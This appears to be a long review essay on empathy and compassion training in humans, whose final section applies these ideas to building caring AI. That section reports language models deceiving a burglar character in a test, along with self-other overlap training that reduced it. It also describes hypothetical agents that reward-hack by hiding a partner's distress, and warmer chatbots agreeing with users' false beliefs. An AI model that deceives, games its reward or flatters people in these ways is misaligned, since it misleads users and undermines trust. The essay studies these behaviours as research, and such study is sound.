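This supports the view that people can care without sharing pain, but it doesn't show that they care impartially. Batson's participants were unfair out of something close to compassion, and the football fans who helped their own side reported more empathic concern for the man they helped. Prinz's preferred substitute, outrage at injustice, has similar problems. Bloom points out that stories about white women being raped helped to provoke lynchings in the American South. Prinz suspects that empathy biases anger, but people in public-goods games also punish generous contributors, which is hard to attribute to empathy for a victim.

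Strong feeling for others can extend to strangers. People who gave a kidney to a stranger seem to respond strongly to strangers' fear. They may be unusual in other ways, but their responses are hard to reconcile with Prinz's claim that empathy is "ineluctably local".

Bloom goes too far when he says that low empathy has no connection with aggression. In 2014, David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson pooled the research and found a correlation of about −.11 between empathy and aggression, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in aggression. That is very weak, as Bloom says, but most of the studies used questionnaires, which measure some kinds of empathy poorly.

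Critics are right that feeling for one person can override fairness, and that people tend to feel more for their own side. But the largest tests have not shown that a single named victim moves people more than other victims do, and empathy may not be what makes people insensitive to the number of victims. There is little evidence that compassion avoids these biases. A hospital can limit the influence of both empathy and compassion by ranking patients by need and waiting time, but its staff still have to care about the children on the list to have a reason to keep it fair.

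## Can empathy and compassion be trained?

Bloom's case for compassion over empathy relies partly on experiments in which Singer's group trained people in one and then the other. If practice can raise compassion while lowering distress, the two are easier to separate than they seem in daily life. This matters to hospitals, because staff who see suffering every day may burn out. Training could change what people feel, how well they understand others or how much they give up to help, but changing one doesn't guarantee changing the others.

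### What people do in a compassion exercise

Most programmes adapt Buddhist meditations in which people direct kind wishes towards a series of imagined people. In a half-hour exercise that Helen Weng's group used, the meditator first pictures a time when a loved one was suffering. She notices the sensations this produces, especially around the heart, and silently repeats a wish such as "May you be free from suffering". She then does the same for herself, a stranger, someone she finds difficult and finally everyone.

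The order matters because beginners may feel nothing when they picture a stranger. *Structural plasticity of the social brain* (Valk, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which people first find the feeling by imagining a baby, a cute animal or a place where they feel safe, then try to keep it while changing its target.

Singer's group also developed a ten-minute exercise for two people, who usually talk through a phone app. One person describes a difficult moment from the past day and something she was grateful for, including how each felt in her body, but doesn't analyse either experience. The other listens without commenting or reacting. After about five minutes they swap roles.

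### Empathy first, then compassion

Singer describes an early experiment with one expert, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. In a scanner, he thought about neglected children in an orphanage from a documentary he had seen the day before. When he tried to share their pain, he reported strong distress, and the regions usually active in empathy for pain responded. When he meditated on compassion, he reported warmth and a wish to help, and regions linked to reward responded instead.

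A study of one monk shows little about other people, so Olga Klimecki, Singer and colleagues trained beginners for *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013). *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) reports that 25 women received the training, 28 women practised a memory technique instead, and the researchers did not assign them to groups at random.

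The trained women first practised sharing others' suffering. When they watched videos of people in distress afterwards, they felt worse than before, and their anterior insula and a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex responded more. They then practised compassion, after which their negative feelings fell back and their positive feelings rose, although the videos still showed suffering. Activity increased in the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and a part of the anterior cingulate cortex further forward. Memory training did not have the same effect as empathy training.

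Every woman in the training group learned empathy before compassion, so some of the later improvement could have come from getting used to upsetting videos. But in an earlier experiment, Klimecki's team gave 28 women compassion training without empathy training and also found more positive feelings than in a group given memory training. A harder problem is that people in compassion training are told to feel warmth toward others. After hours of trying, the women may have reported warmth partly because they knew what the researchers hoped to find. The brain scans make this less likely but don't rule it out, since deliberately imagining something pleasant can also activate reward regions.

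Singer argues from such results that "compassion fatigue", the usual name for exhaustion among carers, is a misnomer because the exhaustion comes from empathic distress rather than compassion. This is plausible, but people's responses to videos in a laboratory are weak evidence about the effects of working for years on a hospital ward.

### The ReSource Project

The ReSource Project, also led by Singer, was a much larger test, with 332 healthy adults in Germany aged 20 to 55. Two groups of about 80 trained for nine months. Both began with a three-month module on attention (Presence) and then took modules on compassion (Affect) and perspective-taking (Perspective) in opposite orders. A third group of 81 did only the Affect module, and 90 people took the tests without training.

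This design lets researchers compare different kinds of training. All three modules had a three-day retreat, weekly meetings with teachers and exercises to practise at home at least five times a week, so enthusiasm or the company of a group should have affected the results of each.

In the Perspective module's own exercise for pairs, the speaker retold an event from the point of view of one "inner part" of her personality, such as a part that worries, and the listener tried to work out which part it was. The table combines results from Valk and colleagues with those from *Specific reduction in cortisol stress reactivity* (Engert, Kok and colleagues, 2017). Cortisol is a stress hormone.

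| Module | Main exercises | Skill or feeling that improved | Rise in cortisol under stress, compared with no training | Where the cortex thickened relative to other modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attending to the breath and body | Attention | No reliable difference | Right prefrontal cortex and ACC, and areas at the back of the brain |
| Affect | Loving-kindness meditation and talking about feelings | Compassion ratings | 32% smaller alone, 48% smaller after Presence | Mainly right frontal and parietal areas, reaching the insula |
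| Perspective | Observing thoughts and identifying inner parts | Questions about others' thoughts | 51% smaller after Presence | Left lower frontal, right temporal and left occipital areas |

The improvement in understanding others is more convincing than the increase in compassion, because it was measured with questions that had right and wrong answers, whereas participants rated their own compassion. Valk and colleagues averaged these ratings over all the videos, including neutral ones in which someone might talk about commuting to work. Participants may have become warmer towards everyone, or they may have started to use the scale differently, though the researchers tried to prevent the latter by defining compassion before each test.

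Attention training alone did not significantly improve compassion or perspective-taking, according to IMPRS NeuroCom's *Improving social skills through mental training changes brain structure* (2017). So the social modules seem to have added something beyond calm and concentration.

### Stress hormones

To measure stress, Engert and colleagues had 313 of the participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a critical audience. The test depends on deception, so each person took it only once. The percentages in the table therefore compare different people and don't show how much any one person's response fell.

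All the trained groups reported 26% to 39% less stress than untrained people. Only the groups that had taken a social module had a smaller rise in cortisol. Heart rate, heart rate variability, a stress-related enzyme in saliva and two markers of inflammation did not differ between trained and untrained people.

The lower cortisol may reflect less fear of an audience rather than more compassion. Both social modules included daily conversations in which people disclosed something personal to a nonjudgmental partner, who changed every week. *Reducing neuroendocrine psychosocial stress response*, a later study of online training, supports this explanation, since exercises with a partner lowered the hormonal response and solitary mindfulness practice did not. Several other teams have found no effect of mindfulness or compassion training on cortisol during a stressful test.

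Other cortisol measures gave a different pattern. *How mindfulness-based training improves stress-related health* reports that the rise in cortisol after waking shrank only with the Affect module. *Contemplative Mental Training Reduces Hair Glucocorticoid Levels in a Randomized Clinical Trial* measured cortisol in hair, which reflects exposure over months. Hair cortisol fell with training regardless of the module, so compassion can't have been the only cause. Participants in that trial also knew whether they were receiving training.

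### Changes in the cortex

The changes in cortical thickness are harder to interpret than the behavioural results, though they attracted the most publicity. Valk and colleagues had expected the Perspective module to thicken the mPFC and precuneus, two main parts of the mentalizing network, but it thickened neither. The Affect module also did not produce the expected increases in the ACC and orbitofrontal cortex. The team suggests that the Presence module had already changed some of these areas, leaving less room for a later increase.

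People whose compassion ratings rose more after the Affect module also tended to show more thickening in the right insula. The correlations in the three groups (.28, .31 and .37) are probably too high, because the team calculated them in areas it had selected for showing the link. Similarly, people whose understanding improved more after the Perspective module tended to show more thickening in the right TPJ. But the areas that thickened on average were mostly not the ones where thickening tracked improvement, so it is difficult to say that training improved a skill by enlarging a particular region.

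A later analysis of brain organisation, *Functional and microstructural plasticity following social and interoceptive mental training*, found differences in tissue structure after the two social modules but no functional reorganisation. MRI can't show which cells changed in either study.

### Whether training makes people give more

Weng's group tested costly helping in 2013. For two weeks, 41 people spent half an hour a day on either compassion meditation or reappraisal, which means reinterpreting upsetting events to feel less bad. Each then watched an online game in which a player with $10 gave only $1 to someone who had nothing. Participants could spend up to $5 of their own money, and the computer would take twice what they spent from the mean player and give it to the victim.

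People who had practised compassion spent $1.14 on average, and those who had practised reappraisal spent $0.62. Participants spent real money, though the other players were fictional. The game can't separate compassion from a wish to punish, because every dollar spent to help the victim also took two from the mean player. Reappraisal might also have made people less generous by dulling their reaction to unfairness, and the trial had no untrained group to test this.

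Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, avoided the problem of punishment with a game in which players moved through a maze towards a treasure and could use up their own keys to open a gate for another player. People helped more after a short compassion training but not after memory training. Those who practised more also showed a larger increase in helping when the other player could not return the favour, which counts against a purely strategic motive.

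Expectations are another possible cause, and few studies control for them well. One trial that did, described in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021), assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion meditation by phone, to a placebo presented as the compassion-enhancing hormone oxytocin, or to a condition that only made them more familiar with those who were suffering. In 2016 the team reported that meditation increased charitable donations relative to the other two conditions, but part of the difference arose because familiarity alone made people less generous. With about 19 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

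The most informative result on helping comes from the ReSource Project. Anne Böckler, Singer and colleagues reported in 2018 that altruistic behaviour increased after the Affect module, an effect Singer describes as unique to that module. People trained in perspective-taking understood others better but did not become more generous. This is good evidence that understanding and caring can change separately in the same healthy adults, and it avoids the problem of comparing people with different psychiatric diagnoses. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on that scale.

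### Who taught the course, and what the control group did

In 2018, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled studies of meditation and prosociality. They found moderate improvements in compassion and empathy, but none in aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection to others. Compassion increased only in studies where the meditation teacher was also a co-author of the study, and only when the control group did no alternative activity, as when its members were waiting for a place on the course.

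The first finding doesn't prove bias, because an author may teach better than a hired instructor. But a teacher who hopes the course will work can pass that hope on to the participants, which may affect their questionnaire answers. The second finding is harder to dismiss. If meditators improve more than people on a waiting list but no more than people doing another activity, the meditation itself may not have caused the improvement. The ReSource Project, the maze game and Ashar's trial are stronger than most of the literature because they compared compassion training with something else.

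If meditation itself produces the benefits, people who practise more should usually benefit more. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 22 programmes that tested this and found few links between the amount of practice and the outcome. In one study of 107 counselling students, more meditation was associated with better self-rated perspective-taking but not with other kinds of empathy. Zeng and colleagues cite another study in which discussing loving-kindness, without meditating, changed people's attitude to themselves. Inaccurate records of practice could hide a real link, and few researchers have assigned people to different amounts of practice.

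A more recent trial of phone-based training also makes the effects look less specific than they did in the ReSource Project. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* found that compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations whether people practised mindfulness on their own or talked with a partner. Self-compassion rose slightly more (0.30 to 0.44), and the ability to work out others' thoughts did not change. Either mindfulness raises compassion after all, or people who volunteer for any such course report more compassion by the end.

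Little is known about how long the gains last. Participants in the ReSource Project returned for tests 4 or 10 months after the training, but Valk and colleagues left those results out of their analysis. People may also stop practising. In one university course that Zeng and colleagues describe, students meditated for an average of 29 minutes in the last week of the course and 15 minutes a week two months later.

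### Beliefs, contact and imagining another's view

Some researchers try to make people more willing to use the empathy they have. In 2014 Karina Schumann, Jamil Zaki and Carol Dweck reported that people made more effort when empathy was difficult if they had read that it can grow. For example, they listened longer to someone of another race telling an emotional personal story. Listening time is a better measure than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether they understood the speaker any better.

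Jason Okonofua and colleagues tried something similar with 31 teachers in five American middle schools. The teachers read and wrote about understanding why pupils misbehave and keeping good relationships with them while disciplining them. In 2016 the team reported that 4.8% of these teachers' pupils were suspended during the year, compared with 9.6% of pupils whose maths teachers had done an unrelated exercise. The figures came from school records, so they don't depend on how empathic the teachers thought they were. But the exercise also gave teachers advice about discipline, which may have mattered more than empathy.

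Telling people to imagine another person's perspective is less effective than its popularity suggests. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which people judged others' emotions, lies or preferences. They found no consistent gain in accuracy from the instruction, although asking the other person did help. A meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) suggests that the instruction doesn't raise compassion much either. People told to imagine someone's feelings felt more concern than people told to stay objective, but about as much as people given no instruction. Part of the effect in experiments like Batson's may therefore arise because the instruction to stay objective reduces concern.

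Contact between groups can change behaviour, though perhaps only towards the people involved. In a study published in 2020, Salma Mousa assigned Iraqi Christians displaced by Islamic State to football teams that were either all Christian or included some Muslims. Six months later, Christians on mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims, but they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in a Muslim area.

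### Drugs and brain stimulation

Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, compares these approaches with drugs and brain stimulation, and concludes that most effects are small to moderate and often short-lived. In the review, mindfulness programmes of more than 24 hours have an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which means the average trained person would score higher than about 64% of untrained people. The effect is 0.24 for oxytocin, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero, and about 0.2 for magnetic stimulation.

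These figures measure different outcomes in different populations, so they can't be ranked against each other. The largest, 0.91 for MDMA-assisted trauma therapy, matches the reduction in post-traumatic stress symptoms in a 2021 trial and isn't an effect on empathy.

MDMA's direct effects on empathy are mixed. In 2014 Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave it to 32 healthy people, who then shared others' emotions more, especially pleasant ones, but became worse at recognising negative expressions. That could make it harder to notice who needs help. Magnetic stimulation is useful for testing what a brain region does, but Niazi finds little evidence that its effects on behaviour last.

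### Feeling, skill and sacrifice

The best-supported effect of training is that people tend to report more warmth towards others after several weeks of compassion practice, although part of this may come from expectation. Evidence that training improves people's ability to understand others' thoughts comes mainly from the three-month Perspective module, which targeted that skill directly. In several controlled studies, people made more sacrifices to help others after compassion training, but most of the studies were small, Singer's group ran two of the main ones, and the sums and favours were modest. No study has shown that a course makes people give up much more for strangers a year later.

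## Can these mechanisms help build AI that cares?

Compassion training starts with people who already care about someone, such as a baby or an old friend. An AI system may not care about anyone, so researchers who want it to act out of concern for people have to build that concern. Several have tried to copy mechanisms from brains, because AI is getting better at understanding people, and understanding them doesn't by itself give it a reason to treat them well.

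### Theory-of-mind tests for language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to predict text by training on a vast amount of writing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can fail when the format changes slightly. They can also correctly predict what someone thinks but not act on the prediction.

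*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who reads the label without looking inside should expect chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. It may have relied on similar stories in its training text. But it had read about transparent bags without ever seeing one, so it may have misunderstood transparency rather than beliefs.

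GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer tests avoid familiar stories. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a model a profession each and had them try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a gardener, and the words are "bread", "spade", "herbs" and "house". If both know both professions, they should pick "herbs", which suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick "house".

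Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models agreed on the expected word in about 20 to 30% of games. When neither knew, almost all the models failed unless instructed to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint. Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, conclude that only frontier models can do the task, but they tested only one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the ten scenarios.

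Other evidence suggests that models do more than repeat familiar stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work on two small models whose internal activity carried separate information about a character's belief and the true state of the world, much as neurons did in Jamali's recordings.

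### A few parameters that matter a great deal

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that a model's theory-of-mind answers depend on. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase the model's errors on false-belief stories, excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made performance much worse, while replacing random parameters had no such effect.

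Changing these parameters also made the models worse at copying out a passage and at a broad test of knowledge, so it would be a mistake to call the parameters a theory-of-mind module. They help many models keep track of word order, and a reader who loses track of whether Sally left before or after the marble moved will fail the story too. In a model that handles word order differently, the team found no small set of parameters with this effect. The ability was also unreliable from the start. Before any change, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 48% of the stories in which someone misses an object being moved, but on only about 23% of those in which the person sees the move.

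### Prediction without concern

A model with a perfect theory of mind might still use it against people. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. Knowing the listener would help a fraudster as much as it would help a doctor persuade a patient to take medicine.

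Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated prediction from concern in simple simulated agents. They borrowed the idea of simulation, since each agent models its partner as an agent built like itself, and added concern as a weight on the partner's outcome. In simplified form, an action is worth

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff,

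where λ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only its partner.

The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − λ), so it should cooperate if λ is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 5λ and defecting at 1, so it should cooperate if λ is above 0.2.

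Two selfish agents never cooperated with each other, even when they could learn about their partner's habits and level of concern. Two agents with the same ability to learn and a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. This largely follows from the formula, but it clearly shows that better prediction can't replace concern.

The weakness is that λ is fixed in advance. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with selfish partners that always defected, and earned about 5 points less per round than they did. It could learn that its partner was selfish but could not withdraw its concern.

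Cooperation is also poor evidence of how much an agent cares. An agent with a λ of 0.3 played against a partner that copied its last move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% when it looked one round further ahead, though its concern was the same in both cases.

### Sharing another agent's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, started from affective empathy. Their agents try to keep their energy at a healthy level, as animals do, and a number called the drive measures how far they are from it. Reward is proportional to the fall in the drive. In the simplest world, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that can't get any. The researchers gave some of the agents with food a drive that included their partner's:

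D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so feeding a hungry partner lowers a coupled agent's drive by 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.5. Not eating gives the agent a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, which raises its expected drive by only about 0.3, so passing the food is worthwhile. An uncoupled agent that passes the food runs the same risk without any reduction in its drive.

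Agents that could see their partner's energy but weren't coupled to it rarely shared food. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy shared food often but indiscriminately. Coupled agents that could see it shared more often when their partner was hungry. So concern motivated the agents to share, and understanding helped them share when their partner needed food.

In a further experiment, agents had to infer their partner's energy from an outward expression. They first learned to read their own expressions, then applied this skill to their partner. In a world where food had to be carried, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when agents were coupled to their partner's state and also used their reading of it as information, compared with about 340 steps when agents read their partner's state but weren't coupled to it.

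As with λ, Yoshida and Man built the coupling in by hand, so the experiment can't explain how concern arises. The worlds are also tiny, and they leave out the main danger of motivating help through shared distress.

### Turning away from someone in need

Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't escape their distress by leaving, as people can, because only food could lower the part of their drive that came from their partner's hunger. In a more complex environment, an agent might find it easier to look away, hide its partner's expression or change how it reads expressions so that it mistakes hunger for contentment than to feed its partner. These would be examples of what AI researchers call reward hacking, getting the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

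Batson's experiments with Elaine suggest a test in which researchers give the agent an easy way to block its view of its partner. If the agent blocked its view and let the partner starve, it was only relieving its own distress. Albarracin's agents seem safer in this respect because their formula includes the partner's payoff rather than a feeling about it. But an agent can act only on its own estimate of that payoff, so one that could alter its estimates might raise them instead of helping the partner.

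### Making "self" and "other" look alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues applied the idea of shared feeling to language models. They cite evidence that people who give a kidney to a stranger show more overlap between responses to their own and others' distress, and that people with psychopathic traits show less. They trained models to process statements about themselves and about someone else more similarly.

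Each training example is a pair of prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The researchers record the model's internal activity at one layer for both prompts and adjust the model to reduce

loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)².

To test deception, they told the model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob and that both wanted to steal the same expensive object. Bob then asked the model which room the object was in. If the model named a room with a cheap object instead, it counted as deceiving him. The table shows how often this happened.

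| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

An earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral, so the starting rate seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

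The training and test prompts are very similar because both involve Bob, theft and a choice of rooms. A model might learn only to answer Bob's question as it would answer its own. In a different story, about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. The training may therefore teach models something broader, but not reliably.

Even if the method always made models honest, honesty isn't the same as care. Someone who cared about the homeowner would have a good reason to mislead a burglar. The comparison with altruists is also loose, because complete overlap between self and other would be closer to emotional contagion than to affective empathy. The trained models still kept some distinction between the two, since at least 95% of the time they correctly identified where Bob thought an object was.

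Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2024 that ordinary learning tends to undo this kind of overlap. Eating chocolate and watching someone else eat it have different consequences, so a system that learns from rewards will come to treat them differently. If he is right, overlap training would have to continue as long as the system keeps learning, or something else would have to reward the overlap.

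### Mirror patterns and modelling by imitation

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for mirror neurons in small artificial networks. The networks learned to choose moves for Frog in a game with a partner called Toad. Both lose energy on rough ground, and a player that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player helps. Wyrick measured how much each artificial neuron's activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller rise as the neuron's score.

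In a network with two hidden layers of 17 neurons, four neurons in the first layer responded to both players' distress. Their strongest pathway led to Frog leaping ahead, which protects Frog. One pathway to helping relied on neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and another combined both kinds of neuron. So telling self from other seems to have mattered at least as much for helping as mirroring did.

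The experiment provides little evidence about caring. The networks learned from moves that Wyrick's program had labelled as best, and Frog benefits from helping because the game stops if either player is stuck. The game also used the same number to represent either player's distress, which makes a shared response unsurprising.

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses simulation theory to help an AI system recognise other agents. The system starts with an agent that has learned to collect food on a small grid. The system watches another agent heading for an edge of the grid while a decoy wanders at random. For each possible action, it predicts what would happen next and how much an agent would value the result. It adjusts these values until the predictions match what it sees, while staying close to the original agent.

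After 35 episodes, the system performed almost as well as the agent it had watched and was imitating, so it had apparently learned to ignore the decoy. But it learned only what the other agent was trying to do. Kuhn and colleagues hope to combine the two agents' goals later, and how they do this will determine whether the system helps the other agent or just predicts what it will do.

### Social instincts and maternal instincts

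Byrnes thinks human concern depends on innate rewards. In a 2024 sketch, he divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers it with built-in rewards, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part can't understand that someone has lost her job. But it may respond to simple signs that a person is thinking about someone else, and to the faint version of her distress that comes with imagining how she feels. If she is a friend, these signals together would be unpleasant, and her relief would be rewarding. If she is an enemy, her distress could be rewarding.

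The sketch fits the evidence that the hypothalamus helps drive care in mice, and it explains why people can understand someone and still wish them harm. However, nobody has found the complete circuit or built it into an AI system. Designers would also have to leave out the response to enemies and prevent reward hacking.

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for AI with something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to build such an AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said Hinton's framing was wrong and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic, but wanted systems built so that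 they can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in limits such as empathy.

Li's objection is strong because good parents often overrule their children, and most adults don't want a machine to decide what is good for them. Biology gives another reason for caution, since even in mice, parental care depends on particular cues and circumstances. Hinton's proposal therefore gives engineers a goal, but knowledge of the parenting circuit isn't enough to reach it reliably.

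### Psychopathy and group bias

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warned that machines with only cognitive empathy would tend towards sociopathic behaviour. The comparison is limited because people with psychopathy want things for themselves, such as money or status, and often act on those wants impulsively. An AI system might be just as indifferent to people without any such motive to exploit them, though the goals developers give it could create one.

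The remedy may differ too. Some offenders with psychopathy respond more normally when someone directs their attention to another's feelings, which suggests they have the capacity to respond. But Albarracin's selfish agents tracked their partners closely and still defected, because their formula gave no weight to a partner's payoff.

Copying human empathy could also copy its bias towards the in-group. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read others' expressions from their own, which works only because all the agents express hunger in the same way. An agent might misread a partner that expressed hunger differently, and so help it less.

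A designer could avoid some of this bias by giving everyone the same λ. But Albarracin's results show that an agent with equal concern for everyone can be exploited. An agent that learned to care more about partners that had treated it well would be harder to exploit, but it might neglect strangers.

### Sympathetic words and the motive behind them

Chatbots already express sympathy fluently, but they learn to do so from human writing and from ratings of their answers. Sounding sympathetic can also conflict with caring about someone's welfare, which sometimes requires disappointing them. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The warmer models made more mistakes, including in medical advice, and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

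To find out whether a system is concerned for people, researchers would need to test what it does when helping someone conflicts with pleasing them or with its other goals. A system's account of its own motives is less informative than a person's, because its training text includes many descriptions of caring that it could imitate.

In 2025 Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues reported nine experiments in which 6,282 people described emotional experiences and received replies written by AI. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than people who thought AI had written it. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped write it.

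In another 2025 paper, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's troubles. The participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew which were which. AI may therefore write better sympathetic messages than many people do, and a low opinion of its words doesn't explain why people value the same message more when it comes from a person. One plausible reason is that a person has to spend time and attention on a reply, which is at least weak evidence that they care.
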